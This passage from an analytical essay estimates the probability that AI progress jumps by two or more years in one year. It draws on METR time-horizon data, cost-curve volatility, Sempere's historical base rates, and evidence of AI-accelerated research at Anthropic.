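Farmer and Lafond's line relating volatility to drift gives a volatility of about 2.2 when extended to a drift of 2.9. At that volatility, making at least two years of average progress in one year requires a positive shock of at least 1.3 standard deviations. The probability of such a year is 9.6% if shocks are Gaussian and somewhat lower if they are heavy-tailed.

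This extrapolates the line to more than three times the highest rate in its data, which is less risky than it may seem because only the ratio of volatility to drift affects the result. At high rates the line implies a ratio of about three quarters, and the fast technologies in the cost data have ratios both above and below that. If AI progress is as smooth as progress in transistors, the chance of a double-progress year is about 2%. The chance is 12% if AI progress is as noisy as that of DRAM, and 16% if it resembles that of DNA sequencing.

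The greater weakness is that horizons and costs are different kinds of quantity. A cost series usually averages over a whole market, while METR's trend follows the best models. A record can't fall when a new model does worse, so a series of records lacks the setbacks that make a cost series more volatile.

### Volatility from four AI models

The alternative is to estimate the volatility from METR's own data. The table shows four successive records among the models that METR remeasured in January 2026. The last column gives the expected log change between the two releases, assuming an 89-day doubling time.

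| Model | Released | Time horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Log change | Expected log change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 (32 to 106) | | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 (74 to 201) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 (117 to 480) | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (170 to 729) | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The gaps between releases vary, so each squared deviation has to be divided by the time elapsed in years, Δt:

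K² = average of (log change − expected log change)² / Δt

This gives a K² of 0.55 and a volatility of 0.74, a third of the value from the cost data. A double-progress year is then a shock of 3.9 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 17,000 if shocks are Gaussian. The probability is about 1,600 times higher with the volatility from the cost data.

The lower figure is estimated from only three changes between four models. A forecaster who treats the drift as known but allows for uncertainty in the volatility has to use a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which raises the chance to 1.5%. The drift is also uncertain. Over these nine months the horizon grew by only 2.2 log units a year, and the volatility around that slower trend is 0.83. Estimating both the drift and the volatility from the same four models, and allowing for the error in each, gives a chance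 of 11%.

| Basis of the calculation | Drift | Volatility | Chance of at least two years of progress in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from the cost data, Gaussian shocks | 2.9 | 2.2 | 9.6% |
| Four AI models, Gaussian shocks, drift and volatility exact | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.006% |
| Four AI models, heavy-tailed shocks, drift and volatility exact | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.3% |
| Four AI models, Gaussian shocks, volatility uncertain | 2.9 | 0.74 | 1.5% |
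| Four AI models, Gaussian shocks, drift and volatility uncertain | 2.2 | 0.83 | 11% |

The 11% is close to the 9.6% from the cost data, but only by coincidence. One figure comes from noisy technologies, and the other comes mostly from uncertainty that more data would reduce.

Measurement error makes the four models even less informative. The intervals in the table correspond to standard errors of 0.25 to 0.37 in log terms, nearly as large as the changes. If these errors were independent, they would produce an apparent volatility of about 0.94 even if true progress were smooth, which is more than the 0.74 in the data. But the errors are partly shared, because every model attempts the same tasks, so the intervals overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. Still, the three changes contain no clear evidence of real volatility.

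A few tasks can create or remove a jump. After correcting a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Without the public tasks, the horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, and nearly all of the difference comes from five machine-learning research tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Compared with Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes (a figure from before the correction), the new model's horizon represents about 100 days of progress with the public tasks and about 40 days without them. The two models were released 73 days apart, so Opus 4.6 appears well ahead of the trend if the public tasks are included and well behind it if they are not.

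One of the method's main authors warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. The imprecision affects estimates of volatility more than estimates of the trend, because errors in individual horizons largely cancel in a slope fitted over several years, but each one adds to the apparent noise.

### A run of good draws or a faster trend

All these calculations assume that the drift since 2024 will continue. METR's data give three different drifts, depending on where the trend begins.

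| Period | Doubling time | Drift per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.3 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.9 |

If a forecaster uses the drift since 2019 as the baseline, an ordinary year at the recent pace counts as 2.2 years of progress. The forecaster should then expect a double-progress year if the recent pace continues, even without a shock.

The faster growth since 2024 could be luck. If the true drift stayed at 1.3 log units a year, two years of growth at 2.9 would exceed the expected total by about 3.1 log units. At a drift of 1.3, the line from the cost data gives a volatility of 1.0, so two years of shocks have a standard deviation of 1.4. An excess at least this large would occur about once in 75 two-year periods, or about once in 700 if the volatility were 0.74. Both figures understate the probability of luck, because people chose the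 starting date after seeing the data. But the drift of 1.3 since 2019 already includes the fast years, so earlier growth was slower than 1.3 and the contrast with recent growth is larger than this calculation assumes.

Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. The agreement is some evidence of a common cause, but weaker evidence than two independent measures would provide, because both give a lot of weight to coding and other work whose results a computer can check.

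Later data provide a better test than the fit itself. If the faster growth came from a run of luck, it should fall back to the old pace, but if the underlying trend changed, it should continue. Epoch AI's index stood at about 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. At the pace from before April 2024, it would have reached about 160 by September 2026, and at the later pace about 166. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. The faster pace has lasted for more than two years, which would take a long run of luck. The uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score, about 151.5 to 158.4, is too small to explain the gap between 160 and 167 by itself.

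No published study seems to have fitted Gaussian and heavy-tailed shocks to an AI series. The closest work compares the shapes of trends. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures from 2023 onward and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. The index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests had all clearly sped up, and two separate straight lines predicted these three measures best. METR's earlier *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* made a similar comparison for 2019 to March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising.

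Two straight lines fit better than one, but this does not mean the change was sudden. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual. The present drift is the best guide to next year if progress changed pace once, in 2024, but it is probably too low a forecast if progress has been speeding up all along.

### Why METR's tasks could hide the next jump

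METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task takes a person more than 30 hours. Only 31 take 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

In the formula for the chance of success, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. Suppose a later model has a horizon of 16 hours at the start of a year, and that the 31 longest tasks each take 12 hours. After an ordinary year at the recent pace, the best model would have a horizon of about 280 hours and should solve 27 of the 31. After a double-progress year, it would have a horizon of about 4,800 hours and should solve 30. The second horizon is 17 times as long, but a few faulty tasks or lucky attempts could hide the difference of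 three tasks in the test results.

Near the limit, better performance can even lower the estimated time horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The real results include some failures at easy tasks, and the fitted curve can fit these only by falling more slowly as tasks get longer, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks.

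METR can restore the measure by adding longer tasks, but timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, and the new tasks may differ in difficulty from the old ones. Between the first version of the test and Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. A jump that appears when the tasks change would therefore be hard to attribute to the models.

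### Sempere's estimate

With so little data on AI itself, a forecaster can start from other technologies. Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each one and judged that 19 had advanced discontinuously, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of these would pass a stricter investigation like the one by AI Impacts. That leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%.

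To estimate the yearly chance of a large jump, Sempere measured how long 11 of the technologies took to reach their first one, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that have such a jump. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a technology ever has one gives about 0.1% a year. For AI, he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which gives about 0.6% for the first year and 5.5% over a decade.

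He describes the adjustment for AI as unprincipled, and he made it partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. Critics replied that GPT-3's accuracy at predicting text followed an existing trend with model size, so any surprise came from how much OpenAI had spent. The 2% is therefore weak as a measurement. The 0.1% is better supported, but it too depends on one person's judgement of 50 histories and on how broadly each technology is defined. A field as broad as robotics has many more areas where a jump could occur than a single product does.

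In the model with ordinary noise and rare breaks, Sempere's 0.6% yearly chance of a break makes little difference if AI is as noisy as the cost data suggest. The chance of a double-progress year rises from 9.6% to about 10.1%, even if every break is large enough to cause one. If the volatility is only 0.74, the same assumption raises the chance from 0.006% to about 0.6%, almost all of it due to breaks.

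Estimates of this kind don't apply to the largest jumps. Many of the historical jumps of a century or more occurred in measures that were improving far more slowly than AI. For AI, even a jump of two or three years would be enormous. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon, ten years of progress in one year would turn a horizon of 16 hours into nearly five billion years of human work.

### Is AI progress unusually lumpy?

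The economist Robin Hanson has argued since his 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a sudden jump would require AI progress to be unusually lumpy, with a few innovations supplying most of the gain. In most industries, progress is the sum of many small improvements, and Hanson sees no good reason to expect AI to be an exception. He also notes that although the most cited papers in any field receive far more citations than the rest, the distribution looks much the same across fields after adjusting for each field's average. If citations roughly measure how much each paper contributes, AI research is no lumpier than other research.

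The usual argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on a few simple insights. Human brains resemble those of other apes, yet only humans build rockets, so a small change in design or size seems to have had a huge effect. AI Impacts finds this unconvincing. It argues that evolution was not selecting for rocketry, so chimpanzees' inability to build rockets is weak evidence about how gradually the ability could have developed. Part of the human advantage may also come from language and shared knowledge instead of better individual brains. Even if intelligence does depend on simple insights, people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps were still rare.

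Hanson relies on citations, but they explain very little of the variation in patents' financial value, and nobody has shown that they track performance gains any better. Two fields could have identical citation distributions even if one depended on a single great discovery.

Reasoning models provide a more direct test. If Epoch AI is right to associate them with the acceleration of 2024, one broad idea had a very large effect on AI, which favours the lumpy view. But the effect came mainly as a faster trend over several years, and the first step equalled less than a year of progress. A great insight seems to need a long series of smaller improvements before it delivers most of its value. This supports Hanson's conclusion about sudden jumps, even though a single idea may have led to much of the progress.

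AI Impacts also considers whether steady technical progress could cross a threshold where its practical effects jump. It argues that if people can foresee a large payoff just beyond the threshold, they will spend heavily to reach it sooner, and the cost will absorb much of the gain. The vulnerability disclosures of June 2026 fit the threshold argument better than this reply, since serious disclosures rose to several times their previous record within months of one model's release. But this is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often thresholds matter.

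### When AI systems speed up AI research

Every estimate based on past technologies assumes that people do the research. If AI systems do a growing share of it, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, which would increase the drift. AI Impacts was sceptical of this argument too, because feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate. It said it would reconsider given strong evidence of an unusually fast loop, or if measurements of the quantities involved suggested very fast growth.

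METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On these figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

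The year to October 2026 therefore amounted to about 1.9 years of progress at Anthropic, by the definition used for cost curves. That alone would not prove that the process has changed, because a year at least that good happens by chance about one time in eight if volatility is three quarters of the drift. The case for a real change depends on the other evidence METR saw, including interviews and the results of unreleased models, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says the company will publish its own analysis.

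The unreleased models also affect whether the change looks like a one-time step or a change in slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone fit a single step at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) He argues that this reading fails once the unreleased models are included, because progress continued at the faster rate. The same pattern separates a change of slope from a level shift in the DNA sequencing data, but here the distinction depends on data about unreleased models that outsiders cannot check.

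Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points a year between November 2025 and September 2026, hardly faster than its pace since 2024. A doubling at Anthropic should have been visible there if it applied to the whole industry. However, the two indexes use different tests, and Epoch AI's figures include only models that outsiders have been able to measure. One company could also speed up by catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own rate without raising the industry's best score. METR itself mentions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

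The feedback loop is also far from complete. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals but only a twofold gain for the company would suggest that something other than individual productivity limits the pace.

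Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates how such a limit would affect the amount of code that Anthropic writes. Suppose coding used to take half of everyone's time and the other work cannot be sped up. Even if coding became instantaneous, researchers could complete at most twice as many projects, and would need only twice as much code. A larger increase in code would imply that the other work is a weaker bottleneck or that much of the extra code has little value. Kwa stresses that the assumptions are his own and that some of his colleagues disagree with them.

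METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. It also finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

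If the pace of progress doubled every year, each year would bring as much progress as two years at the previous year's rate, even if volatility were zero and no single model were a surprise. The 9.6% and 0.006% figures are probabilities of an unusually good year while the drift stays the same. A forecaster who thinks AI research may be automated also needs a separate probability that the drift will rise. The cost data cannot be used to estimate this, because none of the 53 technologies they cover automated the research that improved it.
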